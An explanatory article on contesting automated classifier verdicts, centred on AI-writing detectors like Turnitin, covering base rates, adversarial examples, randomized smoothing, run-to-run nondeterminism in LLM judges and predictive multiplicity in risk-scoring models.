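# Contesting automated decisions: appeals against classifier verdicts and the evidence a stability test would need

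## What a classifier verdict is and what contesting it means

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category. It might label an email as spam, a loan application as high risk, or an essay as "written by AI". Schools, banks, employers, benefit offices and online platforms use classifiers to sort more cases than their staff could read, and people sometimes want to dispute a result that hurts them. In November 2024, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York submitted an essay, and his professor ran it through Turnitin's AI detector, which returned a score of 100% AI. The student's parents tried two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and reported "a 0% chance" of AI writing, according to the Supreme Court, Nassau County, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026).

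### From score to verdict to decision

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Like most classifiers, it first computes a score s, often between 0 and 1, and then compares it with a threshold t. The detector flags the text if s is greater than t. The verdict is the resulting category, flagged or not flagged.

The margin is the distance between the score s and the threshold t. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, a margin of 0.07. Whether 0.07 is large depends on how much the score moves when nothing important about the input has changed.

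Someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice is partly moral. Lowering it catches more students who cheated but also accuses more who didn't. A school that acts on predictions accepts in advance that it will accuse some innocent students, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* as accepting an "inductive risk".

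Real products often combine several of these steps. According to Turnitin's description of its detector after an October 2026 update, a model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences above a set threshold are labeled AI, and the rest are labeled human. The teacher sees a separate figure, the percentage of qualifying text in the submission that probably came from a language model, as Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* explains. A second cut-off applies to this percentage. Below 20%, the teacher sees only an asterisk, because false positives are more likely in that range, according to Turnitin's *How to access the AI Writing Report*. UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* notes that submissions with fewer than 300 or more than 30,000 words of qualifying text get no result.

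A detector can report 100% even when every sentence scores only slightly above its threshold. Suppose it labels a sentence AI if the score is above 0.5, then reports the percentage of the text with that label. If all forty sentences in an essay are equally long and score 0.55, the teacher sees 100%. If twenty score 0.99 and the other twenty score 0.05, the teacher sees 50%. The first essay looks far worse, although half the sentences in the second scored much higher than any in the first.

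This also means the figures in the Adelphi dispute were on different scales. Turnitin's was a share of text, while the family presented the others as a chance. The two are easy to confuse. Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish news report drawing on an interview in The Times, reports the professor as saying that Turnitin had found a 100% probability of AI authorship.

When a detector gives a whole text a single score of 0.9, the score can be read as a 90% chance that the text is AI-written only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the texts that score 0.9 are AI-written. No decision maker has the true probability given everything measured about the text. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a machine learning model supplies only an estimate of it, which depends on the training data and on choices made in building the model. Somebody has to check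 the calibration on texts of known origin, and the check holds only for texts like those.

Even a sound 90% would be the probability that AI wrote the text, not that the student is guilty. The course may permit some uses of AI, so someone at the university still has to decide whether the student broke the rules. Turnitin itself advises teachers to treat the percentage as one data point and never as the sole basis for action.

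### How many flags are wrong

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of innocent inputs that it flags, which for a detector of AI-written text means the share of human-written texts. People often confuse this with the share of flagged texts that are human-written, which is the figure an accused student needs. Calculating the second figure from the first requires the base rate, the share of all inputs that really belong to the flagged category.

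If a detector checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and catches 80% of the AI-written ones, it flags 80 and misses 20. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays, so 9 of its 89 flags, or about 10%, are false. That share changes a great deal with the false positive rate or the base rate (the proportion of essays that are AI-written).

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
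|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | 9.8 | 38% |

The first and last rows use the same detector and differ only in the class. Fewer students cheated in the last class, so a larger share of the accusations fell on students who had not. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are false is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb].

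Vendors' wording is not always clear. Turnitin's *What is AI writing detection?* puts the risk of a false positive at under 1% for a document with more than 20% likely AI text. A quick reader could miss that, if this is a false positive rate in the usual sense, more than one flagged essay in a hundred could still be innocent, as the first row of the table shows.

A school also cannot work out the base rate from the number of flags, because that number includes both correct and false flags. In the six weeks after Turnitin launched its detector in April 2023, the company processed 38.5 million submissions and flagged just under a tenth of them as containing at least 20% AI text, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Suppose the share was exactly 10% and, again, that the detector catches 80% of AI-written work. That share is equally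 consistent with a false positive rate of 1% or 5%. At 1%, about 11% of the submissions were AI-written and 9% of the flags were wrong. At 5%, about 7% of the submissions were AI-written and 47% of the flags were wrong.

The base rate can also spoil a score that somebody has calibrated with care. Suppose the developer did the calibration on a pool in which half the texts were AI-written. In that pool a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a language model wrote the text. Move the detector to a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, and the odds before any test are one to nine. Multiply the two and the odds are even, so the same 0.9 now means 50%. At a base rate of 2% it means about 16%. (All this assumes that the essays otherwise resemble the ones in the pool.)

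A teacher who knows a student's earlier work can start from a better estimate for that student than the class average. This is a good reason to follow Turnitin's advice to weigh the score against personal knowledge of the student, and to be concerned when a university doesn't.

### Contesting and recourse

Contesting a verdict means saying that it is wrong and seeking its reversal. A person seeking recourse instead accepts the verdict and asks what to change to get a better one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting, which aims at a past decision, from recourse, which aims at a future one.

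Their example of recourse is a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, and who can then go and find one. They contrast this with the case of Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder. The complaint in his case was that personality tests irrelevant to low-skill service jobs screened out people with certain mental health conditions. Advice on scoring better next time would not have addressed that complaint.

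Recourse is almost useless for a flagged essay, because it would amount to tips on rewriting the text until the detector stopped flagging it. A student who wrote the essay herself does not get her grade back that way, and she learns to write to avoid being flagged.

Recourse and contesting also require different information. Recourse needs facts that people can change, such as income or work experience, while contesting often depends on facts they can't, such as race or age. An institution loses little by telling people how to qualify next time, but it may face embarrassment or liability if it helps them find its mistakes. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards that evidence might have to meet when someone contests a decision. A triggering standard requires evidence of a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. An overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the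 decision, and a good deal of evidence will meet only the triggering standard.

The literature uses "recourse" in more than one sense. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, observe that "recourse" in the narrow technical sense assumes the decision was correct, whereas legal recourse is about righting a wrong. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, list "enabling recourse" among the purposes of contestability, by which they mean the power to dispute an outcome.

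Under Australia's 2019 draft AI ethics framework, a person could contest the "use or output" of an algorithm. Lyons and colleagues studied 65 public submissions that touched on the subject and found that many submitters also wanted people to be able to contest the design, the training data, the decision rules and the part that humans play. In most disputes, there are five things a person might contest: the facts fed in, the rule, the tool, its application to the case, and the procedure.

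The simplest ground for contesting a verdict is that it rests on wrong facts. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank's system turns down because an out-of-date record shows that her debts are too high for her income. She needs to see the record, correct it and have the bank run the application again, none of which requires her to understand how the model works. Similarly, a student might contest a verdict because the professor uploaded the wrong file.

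An objection to the rule can hold even if the program worked perfectly. A student can argue that the school should not punish AI use of this sort, or that its threshold accuses too many innocent people. An objection to the tool is that it is unfit for the job, whoever the student is, which is hard for individuals to argue without access to the system. Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne publication, describes teachers in Houston who lost their contracts because of an algorithm's performance scores. The company behind the algorithm claimed its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the teachers argued successfully that this secrecy kept them from meaningfully challenging their scores.

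A person can also accept that the tool works well in general but argue that it got their case wrong. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has a specific reason to think he is in the other 5%. Most accused students are looking for a reason like this, but a score alone gives them little evidence for one.

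Of the grounds for contesting a verdict, procedure has the least to do with the program. It covers whether the person got a hearing, whether anyone looked at her evidence, and who decided the appeal. According to Pursuit, when the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, a main criticism was that students had no process for appealing them. The Adelphi court annulled the university's finding partly on procedural grounds.

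Where a human makes the final decision, discrediting the classifier's verdict may not be enough to overturn the outcome. A university whose detector result is discredited, for example, may reply that the professor had other reasons. Huang and Grote leave such cases aside as too complicated for their account. The person deciding can misuse a sound prediction or reach the right answer despite a bad one.

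### Stable is not the same as accurate

If a verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed, that is evidence mainly about the tool and how it was applied to the case. "Stability" covers several properties, and weighing a suitcase at an airport check-in desk shows how they differ. The limit is 23 kg and the scale reads 23.2 kg, so the verdict is "overweight" by a margin of 0.2 kg.

A detector's verdict can be stable in three ways. It is repeatable if the same tool, with the same version and settings, gives the same verdict when run again on the same text. It is reproducible if another operator, a later version or a comparable product gives the same verdict on that text. It is robust if it stays the same under perturbations, which are small edits, such as correcting a typo or substituting a synonym, that should not alter the right answer about who wrote the text.

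The margin matters a lot to anyone disputing a verdict, because a 30 kg suitcase would pass all these checks even on a fairly poor scale, while a 23.2 kg suitcase might fail them on a decent one.

None of this shows that the scale is right. If it adds 2 kg to everything, a 22 kg suitcase will register as overweight every time, whichever way up it lies. If the airport set all its scales with the same faulty weight, the scale at the next desk will have the same error. Similarly, a detector that mistakes plain, formulaic prose for machine writing could flag the same innocent student on every run. Conversely, an unstable verdict may be correct. Turnitin's detector and the two others gave opposite results on the Adelphi essay, so reproducibility had failed, but the disagreement alone could not show which program was wrong.

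A stability test would follow a procedure fixed in advance to measure how often one contested verdict changes when the classifier is rerun, replaced by a new version or given slightly altered inputs. If 3 of 20 reruns reverse the verdict, the flip rate for those reruns is 15%. The test is a proposal that combines existing practices, not an established legal requirement. Stewart, an independent researcher, argues that a person cannot test the verdict in her own case under the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR), the US Fair Credit Reporting Act or the audit rules for AI systems. She would need a new right, which Stewart proposes, to submit altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes. But Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to certain evidence against a decision, including conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models.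 Even on that reading, the right to evidence would not require anyone to run a stability test.

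## How small changes to an input can reverse a verdict

Suppose an AI-text detector gives each word of a 400-word essay a score between 0 and 1, averages the scores, and flags the essay if the average is above 0.50. One student's essay averages 0.51, so the detector flags it. She then replaces ten words, and each new word scores 0.5 less than the word it replaced. The total falls from 204 to 199, the average falls to 0.4975, and the detector no longer flags the essay, although 97.5% of the words are unchanged.

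Eight replacements would have been enough. If the essay had averaged 0.60, with a margin ten times as large, she would have needed 80.

The average hardly changed in this example, but the verdict flipped because the average crossed the threshold. Any rule that sorts a gradually changing score into categories has a boundary where a tiny difference decides the outcome. Adding an "unsure" category in the middle doesn't solve this, because it creates two boundaries. In real detectors, unlike this one, a word's score usually depends on the words around it, so replacing one word can change several scores.

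### How tiny changes add up

The average is a simple case of a linear score, s = w·x + b. The list x contains the input's features, such as the word scores of an essay or the brightness values of an image. The list w holds one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. In the essay example, every weight is 1/400 and b is 0.

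If someone can change each feature by at most ε, they can raise the score most by adding ε to every feature with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every feature with a negative weight. Each change raises the score, so the total increase is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Tiny changes to many features can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose a small color photograph has 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier gives each value a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01. A change of 0.004 in one value is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and nobody would see it. But the absolute weights add up to 1,500, so changing every value by 0.004 in the direction that favors the opposite verdict moves the score by 6, which is enough to reverse a verdict with a margin of 1.

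Researchers found the effect in neural networks before they had this explanation for it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples and produced one for every image they tried. One well-known network labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though the alterations were hard to see. Networks with a different design or different training data also mislabeled many of the altered images, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained network.

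In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear scores, in which small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the result. They tested a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, in the direction most likely to cause an error, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read such digits easily.

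The arithmetic proves that tiny changes can add up, but whether this also explains the failures of deep networks is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output changes less linearly between an image and its adversarial version than in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations, including that networks rely on patterns that help tell categories apart but are easy to disturb.

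The main defense is adversarial training, which searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It helps, but hardened classifiers still make many more errors under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers from a public leaderboard. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% when an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, 30 hardened models averaged 73% on unaltered images and 47% when the attacker was limited to 4 steps.

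Hardening also made the ImageNet models less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same design. A school that insisted on a hardened classifier might therefore get more wrong verdicts on work that nobody had tampered with. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls even this "toy" problem of small, bounded changes largely unsolved after a decade of research.

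### Worst-case, random and ordinary changes

An adversarial example is a worst-case change that someone finds by searching for whatever will flip the verdict. A random change, such as static on a phone line, has no aim. People make ordinary changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as proofreading an essay, converting a file or cropping a photograph. A classifier can do very badly against worst-case changes and quite well against the other two kinds.

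Random changes move the score much less because they mostly cancel out. If a coin flip decides whether each brightness value in the photograph goes up or down by 0.004, the score typically moves by about 0.015 instead of 6. If each of the ten replacements in the essay were equally likely to raise or lower a word's score by 0.5, the student would have about a 1% chance of avoiding the flag, because at least nine of the replacements would have to lower a score.

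*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that flipping a linear classifier's verdict with random noise takes noise about √d times as large as the smallest change that would flip it, where d is the number of features. With 150,000 features, the noise must be almost 400 times as large. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers as long as the boundary does not curve too sharply, and it fitted the deep networks tested in the paper well.

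Experiments have found that classifiers make far more errors when a change is chosen to fool them than when it is random. Szegedy and colleagues searched for small changes to handwritten digits that would fool their network. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made it misclassify every digit. With random noise at a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, it still got 51% right. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for an ordinary image classifier with an accuracy of 94.85%. The strongest attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%, but under small random noise, with a radius of 0.03, its correct answers stayed correct 97.64% of the time. At four times that radius, the figure fell to 47%.

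In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of a photograph slightly to one side, as if the camera had turned a little. A random one-pixel shift changed the label given by a classifier built on the large image model DINOv2 for 2.4% of images. When an adversary could choose the one-pixel shift, the label changed for about 6.6%. For nine-pixel shifts the figures were 4.1% and 15.8%, so the label changed almost four times as often when someone chose the crop to make the classifier fail.

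Unlike random noise, ordinary changes often push a score in one direction. A proofreader who replaces a student's odd word choices with common ones makes many changes of the same kind. If a detector gives common words higher scores, each replacement raises the essay's average. Ten replacements, each adding 0.5 to a word's score, would raise the average of an innocent student's 400-word essay from 0.49 to 0.5025, and the detector would flag her because she had her essay proofread. Neither an attack nor a test with random noise would show how often this happens, so a stability test has to make ordinary changes and count how many reverse the verdict.

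An appeal is mostly about ordinary changes, the kind that essays, claims and photographs undergo before a classifier sees them. A worst-case example is poor evidence in an appeal because someone with enough access to the detector can find one for almost any input, so a student who cheated can produce one as easily as a student who didn't. People also alter texts deliberately to evade detectors. This gives schools a reason to distrust a "human" verdict, but it is weak evidence of whether correcting a typo would remove the flag from an honest essay.

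### How often ordinary changes flip verdicts

Image compression is one of the better-studied ordinary changes. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which some detectors of AI-generated images depend on. *TextRich* (2026) found that moderate JPEG compression cut the share of AI images that one detector caught to nearly zero in all six image categories tested. Other detectors lose less. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lowered JPEG quality from 100 to 50 and kept each detector's decision rule fixed. Accuracy, averaged over real and AI images, fell from 85.0% to 74.2% for one detector and from 91.3% to 81.9% for another, while the paper's own method lost about one point.

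Light compression may have almost no effect. When *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) re-saved images at quality 95, overall performance scores moved by no more than 0.01. According to the same audit, a test can end up measuring the file format. If only the real images in a test set are already JPEGs, the first round of compression affects them differently from the AI images.

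The kind of error a detector makes matters at least as much to an accused person as the number of errors. *REALIS* (2026) reports that compression by neural networks, a newer alternative to JPEG, mainly increased the false positives of conventional AI-image detectors. A photographer whose genuine picture had been compressed this way would be more likely to be falsely accused.

Falls in accuracy also understate how many verdicts change. The fall is the share of answers that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right, as *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) explains. Suppose a file conversion changes 60 of 1,000 verdicts from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, but 100 people get a different verdict.

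In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) took 3,017 English texts labelled hateful or not hateful and generated versions that mixed Tamil and English while keeping the meaning. A classifier scored both versions. The system allowed texts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to human reviewers. The outcome changed for 26.5% of the pairs. For the mixed-language versions, the share of non-hateful texts that the system flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, and the share of all texts sent to reviewers rose from 13.8% to 29.7%.

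Someone who writes in two languages could reasonably complain about those figures. But they are a poor guide to how a typo would affect a verdict. Mixing in a second language is a much larger change, the researchers had trained the classifier on English examples, and many of the changed verdicts only sent a text to a human.

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) may offer the most useful result for someone contesting a single verdict. It studied models that make decisions about data in tables, such as whether an entry is an anomaly, and defined the margin as the gap between the log-probability of the model's chosen answer and that of the next best one. Rewriting the input flips the decision when it pushes this gap below zero. The margin alone was enough to predict how often decisions flipped, assuming that each rewrite nudges the model by a small amount that has little to do with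 the particular case and so flips only borderline decisions.

If essay detectors behaved the same way, a student could learn a lot about how stable her verdict was from the raw score and the threshold, without rerunning the detector. She still wouldn't know whether the verdict was right. On two of the tasks, 17–23% of all decisions were wrong but stable, so rewriting the inputs would not have revealed the errors.

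### Randomized smoothing

A developer can make a classifier more stable with randomized smoothing. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the verdict that most copies receive. A small change to the input can then reverse the result only by changing the majority verdict, which is harder than changing a single verdict near a boundary.

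Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much harder. With two categories and Gaussian noise (noise that follows the bell curve), no change smaller than R can alter the majority verdict, where

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

- R is the certified radius, a distance in the space of inputs. To measure the size of a change, square the change in each feature, add up the squares and take the square root.
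- σ is the standard deviation of the noise that the program adds to each feature.
- p is the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the majority verdict. It has to be above one half.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts p into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

With σ = 0.5, an 84% vote certifies a radius of about 0.5, and a 99% vote certifies a radius of about 1.16. A vote just over 50% certifies a radius close to zero.

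Cohen and colleagues consider the most fragile classifier that could have produced the vote, and show that its boundary is a straight cut at right angles to the change. If the input moves a distance r toward that boundary, the share of copies with the original verdict falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For any other classifier with the same vote, the original verdict keeps its majority for at least that distance, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the classifier works inside. The program can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so it uses a conservative estimate of p, and the guarantee then holds with a high probability that the user chooses.

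Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier, with σ = 0.25, was right for 67% of ImageNet images, and for 49% it was both right and certified at a radius of 0.5. That radius is small, allowing a change of about 4 steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 of a photograph's pixel values.

The guarantee covers only the vote, so a university that ran an ordinary detector once cannot rely on it. The split in votes across the noisy copies still gives the flip rate under that noise.

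Smoothing is harder to apply to an essay because words are discrete. A program can't add 0.25 to the word "however" the way it can slightly brighten a pixel. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) explains that Gaussian noise certifies only a round region of small numerical changes. Other kinds of change need other schemes. For text, the program has to randomize differently, such as by hiding or replacing words, and measure distance differently, such as by counting the words changed. The formula with σ and Φ⁻¹ no longer applies.

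It is still possible to guarantee that a small change won't reverse a verdict. Suppose the program makes many copies of a 400-word essay, hides all but 20 randomly chosen words in each, and uses the majority verdict. Suppose also that 90% of the copies are judged "AI". If someone replaces nine words of the essay, about 63% of the possible copies contain none of the nine, so their verdicts cannot change. Even if the other 37% all switched from "AI", 53% would remain "AI" and the overall verdict would stand. With ten replacements, this is no longer guaranteed. But a detector that sees only 20 scattered words at a time would probably make many more mistakes than one that reads the whole essay.

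## Why the same input can receive different verdicts

The same essay can also get a different verdict if the program's results vary from run to run, or if the vendor has replaced the program since the first run. The developer could also have built an equally accurate model that would give the opposite verdict.

### Rerunning the same program

Some systems classify an input by asking a language model for a verdict, which is called LLM-as-judge. For example, a teacher might paste an essay into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it.

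A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 1, the program draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "AI" has a probability of 70% and "human" has 30%, the program flags the student in about 70% of runs, and two runs disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable word, which here is "AI".

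Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts more repeatable, but some still flip. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports that this cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same verdict on more than 95% of repeat runs at temperature 0, and on as few as 70% at temperature 1.

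Rounding probably causes the remaining flips. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. A student's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this is the main reason language models give varying results at temperature 0. According to a passage from the post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the effect is not unique to graphics chips.

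*GYROval* (2026) describes the lab's experiment, in which one request sent 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. With software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, even though the program always picked the most probable word. More precise arithmetic reduced the variation.

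Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a word only when two words are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that a model completes with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another. But a model may write hundreds of words of reasoning before giving a verdict, and one different word early on can alter everything after it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeat runs at temperature 0, although different wording need not mean a different verdict.

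A conventional detector computes a score without generating text, so it has no such chain of choices. Rounding should reverse its verdict only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often verdicts flip when the operator has taken the usual precautions of fixing the model version and setting the temperature to 0. Four commercial models each judged every pair of chatbot answers ten times, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the set of questions. All four models ran on one cloud platform, and the study did not isolate the cause of the flips.

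The flips were concentrated on close calls. For the main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flip rate on one set of questions was 4.9% overall but about 40% among the pairs whose verdict ever changed, so roughly one pair in eight accounted for all the flips. The overall results were much steadier, and in ten reruns none of the ten chatbots compared switched from beating the baseline to losing to it. A vendor could likewise measure the same accuracy for its detector in every run while the verdicts on individual students changed.

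Operators can remove this variation, but doing so slows the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. The verdict would then be repeatable but no better supported. If "AI" and "human" were nearly tied, the program would choose the same one every time.

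### Updates to the model or threshold

A perfectly repeatable program can still give a different verdict after the vendor changes it. Turnitin, for example, updated its detector in October 2026. If a student appeals against a September flag after that update, rerunning her essay tests the new version, unless the company has kept the old one available.

A changed verdict is easier to explain when the vendor has changed the threshold rather than the model, as long as someone kept the original score. Suppose a detector flagged an essay that scored 0.73 against a threshold of 0.70, and the vendor later raised the threshold to 0.80. The essay is no longer flagged because its score is now below the threshold. If the vendor had replaced the model instead, the essay might now score 0.60, and nobody could tell from the new score alone which model was wrong.

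An update to a classifier, like a file conversion, can reverse many more verdicts than the change in accuracy suggests. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) notes that such differences between a model and its successor are known as predictive churn.

Customers often have little control over which version they use. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. Ayyagari also requested the models by general names, which a provider can reassign to a newer version, and so relied on the version the server reported. A school that recorded only the name of its detector could not later determine which version had flagged the essay.

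### Equally accurate models

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give different verdicts on the same person. Training usually involves some chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, may determine which examples the model learns from first or which ones it leaves out. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people.

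*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives an example with four models and 100 people in four groups of 25. Each model is wrong about everyone in a different group and right about the other 75 people. All four are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. But any two models disagree about 50 people, and every person gets the wrong verdict from one model and the right verdict from the other three.

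Marx and colleagues define two measures of how serious the problem is. Both start from a baseline model h₀, the one that an institution would normally use, and a set S of competing models whose error rates are at most ε higher than the baseline's. For n people with inputs x₁ to xₙ:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people who get a different verdict from at least one competing model: α = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].
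- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of verdicts that could change if the institution switched to one competing model: δ = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they are the same. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. Discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, because two models can give different verdicts only where one of them is wrong. This limit is lower for more accurate models.

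Neither measure shows how divided the models are about a particular person. For that, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define self-consistency as the probability that two models, trained by the same process on different samples of the data, give the person the same verdict. If B₁ of B models flag her and B₀ do not, the estimate is

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

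Suppose a developer trains ten equally accurate detectors in this way, and seven of them flag Maya's essay. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten, and 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree. Her self-consistency is therefore 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

| Models that flag Maya | Models that do not | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 5 | 44% |

With an even split, the figure approaches 50% as the number of models grows. If the school uses one of the ten detectors, Maya counts toward ambiguity in every row except the first, because a single conflicting verdict is enough to count. Like other measures of stability, self-consistency does not show whether the verdict is right.

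Marx and colleagues studied data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They compared the best linear model with others whose error rates were within one percentage point of its own. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people (ambiguity), and switching to a single competing model could change up to 17% of predictions (discrepancy). Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent crime, 72.9% of African Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

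These figures come from a search designed to find every conflict. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models in a more ordinary way and compared the accurate ones, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% in the same COMPAS data. A developer who trains a few alternative models and sees no conflict may therefore have missed some.

The training data can matter as much as the choice of model. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (Black and Fredrikson, 2021) examines cases in which adding or removing one person's training record changes another person's verdict. For instance, a detector might flag a student only because its developer happened to include a particular stranger's essay in the training data.

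Cooper and colleagues drew 101 random samples of the COMPAS recidivism records and trained a model on each. For about half of the people they tested, any two of these models had less than a 70% chance of agreeing on the prediction. For almost a quarter, the chance was about 50%, so the prediction effectively depended on which model the developer happened to train.

### A study of risk scores in Catalonia

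Multiplicity can be much milder in practice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a program that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Staff consider its results when they advise on parole and sentence conditions.

The researchers assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Each record had 43 features, such as age at the time of the crime, level of education and conflicts with other inmates. With officials from the justice department, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm. It labeled people as reoffenders if they committed a new crime and returned to prison for it within five years of release. By that definition, 39% reoffended. The researchers trained their models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881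 people released in 2019.

The models were simple scoring systems that added a whole number of points for each risk factor. Removing a risk factor could never raise a person's score. For each of ten random seeds, the researchers searched for models with error rates within one percentage point of the best one found from that seed. They kept those with the smallest differences in error rates between demographic groups, which produced a pool of 78 models.

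Two models drawn at random from the pool gave a random person the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the threshold, as expected if different models shift each score slightly. The number of points for the same risk factor varied a lot between models, so they were not near copies of one another.

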